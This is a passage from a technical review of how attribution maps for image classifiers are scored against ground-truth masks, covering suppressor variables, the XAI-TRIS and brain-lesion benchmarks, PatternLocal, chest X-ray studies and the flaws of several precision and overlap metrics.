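Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark to measure this kind of false positive in images. Each image has 64 × 64 grey pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. There are four tasks, with 40,000 images in each dataset:

- Linear: one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right. The shape is added to the background.
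- Multiplicative: the positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background values.
- Rigid: a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations.
- XOR: every image contains both shapes, and each is either added or subtracted. In one class the two shapes have the same sign, and in the other they have opposite signs.

In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the mask covers both positions in every image, because a missing T is as informative as an L. The masks fill about 12.5% of the image, except in the rigid task, where the shapes are smaller and fill about 1.6%. (Blurred edges make the true fractions slightly higher.)

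The background is white noise, correlated noise or a grey photograph from ImageNet. White noise is independent from pixel to pixel. The researchers make correlated noise by blurring white noise, which gives nearby pixels similar values and creates suppressors. A pixel just outside the T has almost the same noise as a pixel just inside, so a model can subtract one from the other, as in x₁ − x₂.

The next table gives the test accuracy of the three kinds of model in the 2023 preprint: logistic regression, a fully connected network (MLP) and a convolutional network (CNN). The number in brackets is the weight of the shape, where 0 leaves only background.

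| Task and model | White noise | Correlated noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, logistic regression | 89.7% (0.03) | 100.0% (0.02) | 87.5% (0.1) |
| Linear, MLP | 87.9% (0.03) | 100.0% (0.02) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Linear, CNN | 90.1% (0.03) | 99.9% (0.02) | 93.9% (0.1) |
| Multiplicative, MLP | 85.8% (0.64) | 89.2% (0.04) | 91.2% (0.3) |
| Multiplicative, CNN | 100.0% (0.64) | 98.5% (0.04) | 91.3% (0.3) |
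| Rigid, MLP | 88.9% (0.575) | 99.5% (0.375) | 92.0% (0.6) |
| Rigid, CNN | 100.0% (0.575) | 100.0% (0.375) | 99.9% (0.6) |
| XOR, MLP | 99.9% (0.1) | 100.0% (0.1) | 99.9% (0.2) |
| XOR, CNN | 100.0% (0.1) | 100.0% (0.1) | 100.0% (0.2) |

On the linear task, all three models are more accurate with correlated noise than with white noise, although the shape is fainter. This is probably because they can subtract correlated noise, whereas one pixel of white noise can't be used to predict the next.

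Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on these models, along with four baselines that don't use the model: a random map, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors. The attribution methods often did no significantly better than the random map and the edge detectors. Maps for different architectures also differed greatly, even on the same task.

Failing to beat a random map is worse than failing to beat an edge detector, because a random map's top pixels cover only about 12.5% of the mask, or 1.6% in the rigid task. Edge detectors are a stronger baseline here because the shapes have clear outlines, which a filter can find without any information about the model.

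### Scores that play down missed pixels

Clark and colleagues use two scores. The first, which they call precision, is relevance rank accuracy. For the second, they divide the earth mover's distance between map and mask by the longest distance in the image, then subtract the result from 1.

XAI-TRIS does not use F1, and its reason for playing down missed pixels is also an argument against F1. A model may need only part of the mask, like the network that ignored the central objects. In the linear task, a network can solve the task using only the T, and a map that marks only the T is then correct but has an F1 of 0.67.

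Clark and colleagues admit that their scores do not fully solve this problem. The map that marks only the T has a relevance rank accuracy of about 0.53, because it marks half as many pixels as the mask contains and zero-valued pixels fill the remaining top ranks. Its earth mover's score also falls, because half the attribution has to move across the image.

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) adds a third score, importance mass accuracy, which is another name for soft precision. It gives the T-only map a perfect 1 but, like any form of precision, favours methods that mark very little.

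EXACT is a prototype online platform for such tests. Researchers submit the code of an attribution method, and the platform scores the method against known masks and places it on a leaderboard. Researchers can then compare methods from separate papers on the same data.

One of the planned datasets shows a suppressor especially clearly. In each 8 × 8 pixel image, the signal is two blobs on the left side, and a distractor unrelated to the label is two blobs along the top. The signal and distractor overlap in the top left corner. The top right blob contains only the distractor, so a model can use it to remove the distractor from the top left corner. A map that marks all three places equally has a soft precision of 2/3 when scored against the signal and 1 when scored against everything the model uses.

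*EXACT* takes this dataset from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which found that many methods, including SHAP and LRP, could not reject suppressors. The paper also cautions that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications.

### What should count as important

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should mark an input as important only if the input has a statistical link to the label. Their reasons come from how people want to use the maps. A doctor who sees a map highlight tissue unrelated to the disease might reject a good model. A scientist looking for new disease markers could follow a false lead. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another input, and the map does not show which.

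They even question whether the model "uses" x₂ at all. Its output, x₁ − x₂, always equals z, which is independent of x₂. If the noise changes in the real world, both inputs change together and the output stays the same. Editing x₂ alone does change the output, and deletion tests make this kind of edit. They therefore give higher scores to maps that mark suppressors, as Wilming and colleagues show for pixel flipping, a common deletion test.

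The opposing view is that a map should credit every input that the model's output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues made it an axiom that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get some credit. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 0.7) changes x₁ − x₂ from 0 to −0.7, so x₂ must get credit. The label-based rule forbids crediting x₂, so no method can satisfy both the rule and the axiom. A defender of the label-based rule could reply that neither point occurs in the data, where x₁ − x₂ is always 1 or −1.

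Researchers who use Shapley values disagree about a similar question. Computing a Shapley value requires filling in the inputs that have not yet been added. The interventional version fills them in independently of the known inputs, while the conditional version uses values that are likely given the known inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both sides. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the interventional version because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on inputs that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application.

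However, the conditional version does not remove suppressors. The next table shows both versions applied to x₁ − x₂ for two inputs with z = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 1. The last two columns give the credit for x₁ and x₂.

| Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 and −0.7 | 0.97 and 0.03 |
| −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 and 1.2 | 0.40 and 0.60 |

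In the first row, the conditional version gives x₂ almost no credit, because x₁ alone clearly points to the right class. In the second row, x₁ alone points to the wrong class and x₂ corrects it, so x₂ gets most of the credit. It is hard to call that credit a mistake, although x₂ has no link to the label. In this second row, soft precision against the label-based mask is 0.40 for the conditional version and 0.14 for the interventional version.

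The label-based rule also has trouble with the XOR task in XAI-TRIS. Each shape is bright in half the images of either class, so no single pixel is linked to the label. Taken literally, the rule would make every pixel in the mask a false positive. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are associated with the label by construction. But like a pixel in these shapes, a suppressor is uninformative alone and informative in combination with others. They differ in that the label determines the shapes but doesn't affect the background. Drawing the mask therefore requires knowing how the data came about, which researchers rarely know for photographs.

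Haufe and colleagues accept that some users need the model-based answer, such as a developer who wants to remove unused inputs. The choice between a label-based and a model-based mask can change the score a lot. Suppose a network recognises a shape of 64 pixels and uses 128 background pixels as suppressors, to cancel noise. A map that marks all 192 pixels has a precision of 1/3 against the label-based mask and 1 against the model-based mask. Reporting both scores would show how much of the apparent error comes from suppressors.

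### Removing suppressors from a map

For linear models there is a simple remedy, called Pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output. The covariance of x₂ with x₁ − x₂ is zero, so the suppressor disappears from the map. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this idea to other models with a method called PatternLocal:

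1. LIME or a similar method fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one image.
2. PatternLocal applies this linear model to the training images, giving more weight to those similar to the image.
3. It then regresses each input on the linear model's output, and the coefficients become the map.

They illustrate this with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise and the label is the sign of s₁ × s₂. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁ × s₂. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), so the suppressor x₃ usually gets credit. If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3). Whenever the label is −1, x₃ gets as much credit as x₁ and x₂ combined, so soft precision is 0.5 with x₁ and x₂ as the ground truth.

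PatternLocal gives x₃ a value of zero because the contributions of d to the covariance cancel. But this derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood the inputs are hardly correlated, so the map would resemble the original weights and x₃ would again get a nonzero value.

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal did much better than the other methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, by both earth mover's distance and soft precision, except on the rigid task with correlated noise, where the edge detectors did as well or better. In a smaller XOR test, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced white noise with correlated noise. PatternLocal remained stable while all the other methods got worse. This is the best evidence that PatternLocal deals with suppressors.

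The comparison favours PatternLocal in one respect, because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned four of its settings against the masks of validation images, while the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation had nothing to tune. Someone explaining a real network would not have such masks.

### Artificial lesions in brain scans

*Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (Oliveira, Clark and colleagues, 2023) presents a more realistic test, which adds three to five artificial lesions to scans of healthy brains. The network has to tell round lesions from irregular ones, and the lesions form the mask. Brain tissue outside the lesions may act as a suppressor, because it can help the network remove the tissue pattern underneath a lesion.

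They measured relevance rank accuracy on 2,371 images that all the compared models classified correctly. The maps still ranged from very good to very poor. Networks pretrained on photographs were more accurate than networks pretrained on brain scans, but among equally accurate networks, those pretrained on scans had better maps. DeconvNet's false positives formed a regular grid over the brain, especially in the networks pretrained on photographs, so some false positives in this test do not come from suppressors.

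Gjølbye and colleagues used smaller versions of these scans to test PatternLocal. They scored each map twice, once in full and once with only the values above 0.9. Soft precision in the table is 1 minus their "importance mass error". For earth mover's distance (EMD), lower is better.

| Method | Soft precision, full map | Soft precision, above 0.9 | EMD, full map | EMD, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
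| PatternLocal | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.102 | 0.158 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.103 | 0.171 |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.124 | 0.171 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.124 | 0.167 |
| Sobel filter | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.137 | 0.276 |
| Laplace filter | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.131 | 0.185 |

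Gjølbye and colleagues consider the cut-off more realistic and see the results as evidence that PatternLocal reduces false positives. PatternLocal does have the lowest earth mover's distance with the cut-off, although integrated gradients does equally well without one. On soft precision, which measures false positives more directly, PatternLocal scores only 0.17, compared with 0.46 for integrated gradients.

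That lead is less impressive because the scores for integrated gradients vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.43. With such a high cut-off, its map may contain only a few pixels, which lie either inside or outside a lesion. A single correct pixel has a soft precision of 1 but a poor earth mover's distance, because its attribution has to be spread to all the other lesions. PatternLocal keeps 2.5 superpixels on average, which can cover more of the lesions but spill over their edges.

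### Watermarks and bright pixels

Some attribution outside the label-based mask may have little to do with suppressors. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the class but could act as a suppressor. In the third, the training images had no watermarks.

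The networks from the first setting used the watermark to help tell the animals apart. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. One would expect their maps to highlight the watermark much more than the other networks' maps do.

But in all three settings, five attribution methods gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in attribution, while whether it had been a clue or uninformative during training explained only 2% to 3%. Suppression cannot be the main cause either, because the watermark received even more attribution in networks trained without it.

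Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow what stands out in the image. A defender of the model-based view could object that an unfamiliar watermark may affect the network. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one, so some of the attribution to the watermark could be faithful.

The researchers also reversed the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had low values, and retrained the networks. The new networks were about as accurate as before, but GradientSHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did too, except in the networks trained without watermarks. A simple explanation for the integrated gradients result is that a baseline of zero now means white instead of black, so a bright watermark is close to the baseline and receives little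 attribution.

Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions and other conspicuous targets may inflate benchmark scores, and they call for targets that blend into the background. The edge detectors scored low on the brain scans, which suggests that edges alone are not enough to locate the lesions, but the lesions' brightness might be.

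## Medical images and object outlines: when the mask is not what the model used

For real photographs and scans, a person usually draws the mask. For example, a radiologist outlines a tumour, or an annotator draws a box around a dog. The mask shows where the object is, but the model may use only part of that region, or something outside it.

Suppose a dog fills 20,000 pixels of a photograph, 4,000 of them on its head, and a classifier recognises dogs by the head alone. Another classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, but it has learned to use a marker in the corner of the image, because the hospital whose X-rays carry the marker treats many pneumonia patients. The expert's mask for the X-ray covers the diseased part of the lung.

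| What the classifier uses | What the map marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | Head (faithful) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Dog's head | Whole dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hospital marker | Marker (faithful) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital marker | Diseased lung | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both faithful maps score lower than maps that misrepresent what the model used. Precision alone would be a fair score for the map of the dog's head, but no score based on the mask is fair to the map of the hospital marker. The precision of 0 is still a useful warning about the classifier, but a researcher who takes it as a grade for the attribution method may discard the method that exposed the problem. Hand-built networks avoid this ambiguity, but doctors don't use them to diagnose patients.

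### Boxes and outlines

Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines, but they include background. An ellipse fills 79% of the smallest box around it, so a map that marks the ellipse exactly has a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.88 against the box.

Large boxes also favour diffuse maps. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared ten sets of maps on photographs from PASCAL VOC, where the boxes cover 44.4% of the image on average, and on brain scans, where the tumour outlines cover about 3.3%. Their own method, SVD-Fusion CAM, weights each location of a feature map separately, as HiResCAM and LayerCAM do, whereas Grad-CAM gives the whole feature map one weight. The table shows the IoU for five of the ten sets, with maps cut off at half the maximum.

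| Method | Soft precision, boxes (median) | IoU, boxes | IoU, tumour outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 78.3% | 26.1% | 15.4% |
| HiResCAM | 73.0% | 34.8% | 14.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 37.8% | 11.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 64.5% | 42.8% | 12.8% |
| LayerCAM | 60.9% | 39.8% | 14.7% |

SVD-Fusion CAM puts the largest share of its attribution inside the boxes but has the lowest IoU of these five methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that diffuse maps score higher on large boxes because they cover more of the box. For objects that fill less than a tenth of the image, their method has the highest IoU of all.

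A map that marks every pixel has an IoU equal to the fraction of the image that the mask covers. On these photographs, its average IoU would be 44.4%, higher than that of any method tested. On the tumour outlines, it would be only 3.3%, and every method scores higher.

Radiologists' boxes have the same weakness, because much of the tissue inside them may be healthy. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* uses such boxes to train networks on chest X-rays, penalizing them when their Grad-CAM maps highlight pixels outside the boxes. The researchers then measure "top saliency precision", which is the precision of the highest-valued half of the pixels, and "all saliency precision", which is soft precision.

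As the researchers increased the penalty, top precision fell and all precision rose. An invented image of 100 pixels, 20 of them in the box, shows how this can happen.

| Map | Top precision | All precision |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: 1 at all 20 box pixels and 30 others, 0.5 elsewhere | 20/50 = 0.40 | 20/75 = 0.27 |
| Concentrated: 1 at 5 box pixels, 0.05 at 45 others outside the box, 0 elsewhere | 5/50 = 0.10 | 5/7.25 = 0.69 |

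The concentrated map has only five strong pixels, so the top half has to include 45 very faint ones. Because top precision always marks about half the image, it can't exceed 0.4 when the box fills a fifth of the image, while all precision can reach 1. This makes all precision the better guide for a map with a few strong spots. A smaller top share would make the two scores easier to compare.

The fall in top precision is still odd. The training penalty is 1 minus top precision, so a stronger penalty should have raised top precision. One possible reason for the fall is that a hard cut-off gives the training algorithm no gradient, so training has to rely on an approximation.

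Training against the boxes also makes agreement with them harder to interpret. The network may have learned to use the diseased tissue, or only to produce Grad-CAM maps that stay inside the boxes. All the scores in this study compare maps with boxes, so they do not show which it learned.

### Evidence around a tumour

Outlines can miss relevant context too. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a possible example when they compared two kinds of brain tumour, gliomas and meningiomas. They measured "lift", which is soft precision divided by the mask fraction, so a uniform map has a lift of 1. Their method's median lift was 4.20 for meningiomas but 1.73 for gliomas, although the two fill similar shares of the image (4.7% and 3.9%).

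They suggest that the difference comes from where the classifier finds its evidence. Meningiomas have sharp edges, and most of what identifies them lies inside the mask. Gliomas grow into the surrounding brain and cause swelling there. If the classifier uses the swelling, a faithful map has to highlight tissue outside the mask, so its lift will be low.

This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their other results point to a second possible cause. They randomised the network's final classification layer and checked how much each method's maps changed. The maps of LayerCAM and Eigen-CAM, which is based on the main pattern in the network's activations, hardly changed at all. Yet both methods also have a lower lift for gliomas:

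| Method | Correlation with original map after randomising | Lift, glioma | Lift, meningioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| LayerCAM | 0.92 | 1.50 | 2.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 1.30 | 3.01 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 0.28 | 1.73 | 4.20 |

Part of the gap may therefore exist because meningiomas stand out more in the scan. The gap is wider for the two methods that depend more on the classification layer, which fits the suggestion about swelling. A more direct test would be to replace the swollen tissue with realistic healthy tissue and measure how far the glioma score falls.

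### Chest X-rays and larger models

Several studies have compared attribution maps with radiologists' annotations of chest X-rays, including the influential 2022 benchmark CheXlocalize by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and others. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, all seven attribution methods it tested were worse than radiologists at locating the ten conditions studied. The team suspected that coarse maps were one cause. A typical map had 14 × 14 cells, while the X-rays had about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, so each cell covered about 20,000 pixels.

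Rajpurkar concluded that the maps were not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. That conclusion is fair, but the comparison with radiologists is weaker evidence about faithfulness. The radiologists were looking for the disease, whereas an attribution method has to show what the network used. If the network used something other than the disease, even a perfect attribution method would score lower than the radiologists.

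Later studies have varied the network, the baseline and the way the map is made. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger networks produce maps that agree better with human masks. They trained or fine-tuned eleven networks of 7 million to 303 million parameters on three datasets: chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays with pneumothorax. They applied five attribution methods to each network.

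Network size made little difference. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests within families of similar networks. In 48 tests they found no significant difference between sizes, and the largest network came first in only 11. Most of the differences were negligible or small.

The agreement was low, even for networks that classified almost perfectly. The next table gives the range of relevance rank accuracy over the eleven networks. A random ranking would have an average score equal to the mask fraction.

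| Dataset | Mask fraction | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.20–0.35 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.31–0.46 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.014–0.033 | 0.009–0.024 |

Cedro and Chlebus describe the pneumothorax scores as near zero and suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the masks. They also mention that the masks are tiny, which matters because a random ranking scores lower when the mask covers a smaller fraction of the image. The best pneumothorax score for integrated gradients is 2.3 times what a random ranking would get, compared with only 1.2 times on the pets, so the method does better relative to chance on the dataset where it seems to fail. The absolute scores are still too low for a doctor to find a pneumothorax with these maps.

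A network that relies mostly on faces would also produce low scores on the pet images, because the masks cover the whole animal and the top-ranked pixels have to fill the entire mask.

### Dual-polarity precision

Cedro and Chlebus also propose a score that takes account of signs. Dual-polarity precision is the average of two shares:

- the share of the positive attribution that lies inside the mask
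- the share of the negative attribution that lies outside it

If a map places all its attribution at random, the first share is q and the second is 1 − q, where q is the mask fraction. Their average is 0.5 for any mask size. This seems convenient, but many other maps also score 0.5:

| Map, with equal amounts of positive and negative attribution | Positive inside | Negative outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
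| Everything inside the mask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Everything outside the mask | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Random, with a mask fraction of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When positive and negative values are spread over the image in the same way, the two shares add up to 1 and the score doesn't depend on where the attribution lies. On all three datasets, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and the plain gradient score between 0.495 and 0.504 for every network. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that the score hardly distinguishes between networks for these methods. The methods' maps probably mix positive and negative values finely, as integrated gradients did on the photo mosaics, so a score near 0.5 doesn't show that the maps are random.

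Grad-CAM has no negative values, so its second share is 0 and its score can't exceed 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus give 0 as the baseline for such methods, but a uniform positive map would score q/2, which is 0.15 for the pets. Grad-CAM's best score there is 0.225, so 45% of its attribution lies on the animal, compared with about 30% for a uniform map. Reporting the two shares separately would avoid most of these problems.

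### Baselines for medical images

The choice of baseline can cause false positives and missed pixels on any network. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* tests this for integrated gradients on brain scans, chest X-rays with pneumothorax, and manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus. A black baseline works poorly for manometry because disease can appear as missing pressure, which the recording shows as low values. Those values are close to the baseline, so integrated gradients gives them almost no attribution even if the classifier relies on them.

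The researchers instead use a healthy version of the same patient's image as the baseline. They generate it with either an autoencoder that gets feedback from the classifier or a diffusion model that does not. They score the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, MSE and the share of attribution outside the mask. Lower is better for the last two.

| Map | Precision-recall area | MSE | Share outside mask |
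|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, white baseline | 0.15 | 0.0136 | 0.90 |
| Chest X-ray, blurred baseline | 0.14 | 0.0133 | 0.87 |
| Chest X-ray, healthy version (diffusion) | 0.15 | 0.0131 | 0.85 |
| Manometry, black baseline | 0.19 | 0.0450 | 0.85 |
| Manometry, healthy version (autoencoder) | 0.32 | 0.0416 | 0.72 |
| Manometry, image minus healthy version (autoencoder) | 0.33 | 0.0588 | 0.87 |

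On the chest X-rays, the white baseline ties for the largest precision-recall area, but the blurred baseline does better on the other two scores. These differences are small, but the scores conflict much more on manometry. There, the map in the last row, made by subtracting one image from the other without integrated gradients, has the largest precision-recall area and the worst MSE, and more of its attribution lies outside the mask than with a black baseline.

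The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on the order of the pixel values. The subtraction map ranks many diseased pixels near the top, but it also picks up every small flaw in the generated image, and these flaws add up over the background. A reader could use the map to find the strongest spots but would be misled by treating its values as shares of the evidence.

MSE is hard to interpret on the chest X-rays. If the masks are about as small as the pneumothorax masks in Cedro and Chlebus, which fill 1.4% of the image, a blank map would have an MSE of about 0.014. The integrated gradients maps in the study have MSEs from 0.0131 to 0.0160, so some of them would score worse than a blank map.

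The healthy baselines agree best with the masks overall, but part of that advantage comes from how they are made. If the generator changes only the diseased tissue, all other pixels match the baseline and get no attribution, regardless of how the classifier uses them. For example, a hospital marker that the diffusion model left untouched would get no attribution even if the classifier relied on nothing else. The classifier would then still report disease in the "healthy" image, so researchers should check its score for the baseline before they trust the map.

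### A map confined to the mask

In the same study, the researchers also examined whether ablation tests, a form of deletion test, could replace masks. They took the maps made with the black baseline and set every value outside the mask to zero, so the resulting maps have no false positives. If ablation tests rewarded attribution on diseased tissue, removing pixels in the order these maps rank them should quickly lower the model's confidence.

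The confined map was not consistently among the best, especially when the test removed individual pixels instead of growing squares. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* offers two explanations. The classifier may use information outside the annotated region, which the confined map leaves out. Or the replaced pixels may make the image so unfamiliar that the classifier's output depends little on which pixels are missing. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the results also changed with the replacement value.

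The way the test works may be a third reason. Once it has replaced all the pixels in a small mask, the remaining pixels are tied at zero, so it replaces them in an arbitrary order. A complete map still has a meaningful order at that point.

The researchers decided not to use ablation to measure medically meaningful attribution. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves open the first explanation, that the classifier uses tissue outside the masks. If it does, some of the attribution that their main scores count as false is correct.

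### Precision and sensitivity in Soft-CAM

Making the map part of the network, as PiNets do, can reduce the doubt about the attribution method. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) replaces the last layers of a standard network with a layer that produces a coarse map of evidence for each class. The network averages each map to get the class score, so the map shows exactly which cells contributed. But as with PiNets, the evidence behind a cell can still come from elsewhere in the image.

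Djoumessi and Berens trained three versions of a model to detect pneumonia. The "sparse" version is trained with a penalty that pushes weak evidence to zero. The "ridge" version has a penalty that shrinks large values but leaves many small ones, and the basic version has no penalty. They compared the maps with boxes drawn by radiologists. Their scores, activation precision and activation sensitivity, are soft precision and soft recall computed only on the maps' positive values.

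The next table gives the results for networks based on ResNet-50. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which may differ from the average F1 over images.

| Map | Activation precision | Activation sensitivity | F1 from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-CAM, sparse | 0.654 | 0.182 | 0.28 |
| Soft-CAM, basic | 0.526 | 0.251 | 0.34 |
| Soft-CAM, ridge | 0.440 | 0.316 | 0.37 |
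| Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.252 | 0.34 |
| Score-CAM | 0.470 | 0.318 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.286 | 0.040 | 0.07 |

(Score-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score depends on it, without using gradients.)

The sparse version has by far the highest precision but the lowest F1 of the three Soft-CAM versions. It would suit a doctor who wants to know which spot to check first, while the ridge version would be better for judging how far the disease extends. Each map shows exactly the evidence its own network uses, so all three are equally faithful in that sense, and they differ because the networks learned different things.

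Djoumessi and Berens describe activation sensitivity as the fraction of the box that the map covers, but the score also depends on how strong the map's values are. A map with a value of 0.2 at every pixel in the box scores 0.2, even though it covers the whole box. This probably explains part of the very low score for integrated gradients, whose maps often have a few extreme pixels and many faint ones.

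### Agreement with experts and faithfulness

Djoumessi and Berens also measured faithfulness with a deletion test, which hides the highest-ranked patches of an image. *Soft-CAM* calls this test "sensitivity" too, but it is unrelated to activation sensitivity. The next table compares two methods on two kinds of eye image, again for ResNet-50. Agreement is the share of the 15 strongest patches that touch a lesion marked by a clinician. A lower deletion score is better.

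| Images and method | Agreement | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, sparse Soft-CAM | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Retinal photographs, guided backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Retinal cross-sections, sparse Soft-CAM | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Retinal cross-sections, guided backpropagation | 0.36 | 0.80 |

On the cross-sections, sparse Soft-CAM does better on both scores. On the photographs, it agrees more with the clinicians, but hiding the patches chosen by guided backpropagation lowers confidence more. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that networks may use signals that clinicians do not see. That is possible, but the two methods explain different networks, and one network may react more strongly to hidden patches.

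The main defence of expert masks is that agreement with clinicians matters in its own right. A doctor has to decide quickly whether to trust a prediction, and a map that highlights the lesion lets her check the prediction against her own judgement. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a map far from the expected region is a reason to review the case, even if the prediction turns out to be correct. Over many patients, low agreement can also reveal a classifier that is accurate for the wrong reasons. Cedro and Chlebus also want hospitals to consider these scores alongside accuracy when choosing a model.

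This defence works only if the maps are faithful. Low agreement can reveal a hospital marker only if the attribution method highlights the marker when the classifier uses it. If researchers choose methods by their agreement with experts, they tend to favour maps that highlight the lesion whatever the classifier uses. This is a practical concern. On the brain tumours, LayerCAM's highest pixel fell inside the outline in 31% of images, more often than for any other existing method that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested, yet its maps hardly changed when the team randomised the classification layer.

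Before comparing a method's maps with expert outlines, researchers should establish that the maps respond to the model, for example by randomising the model's weights or by planting a marker and checking that the maps highlight it. Agreement with experts is then informative about the model. Without that step, a high F1 against a radiologist's outline may mean only that the lesion is easy to see.
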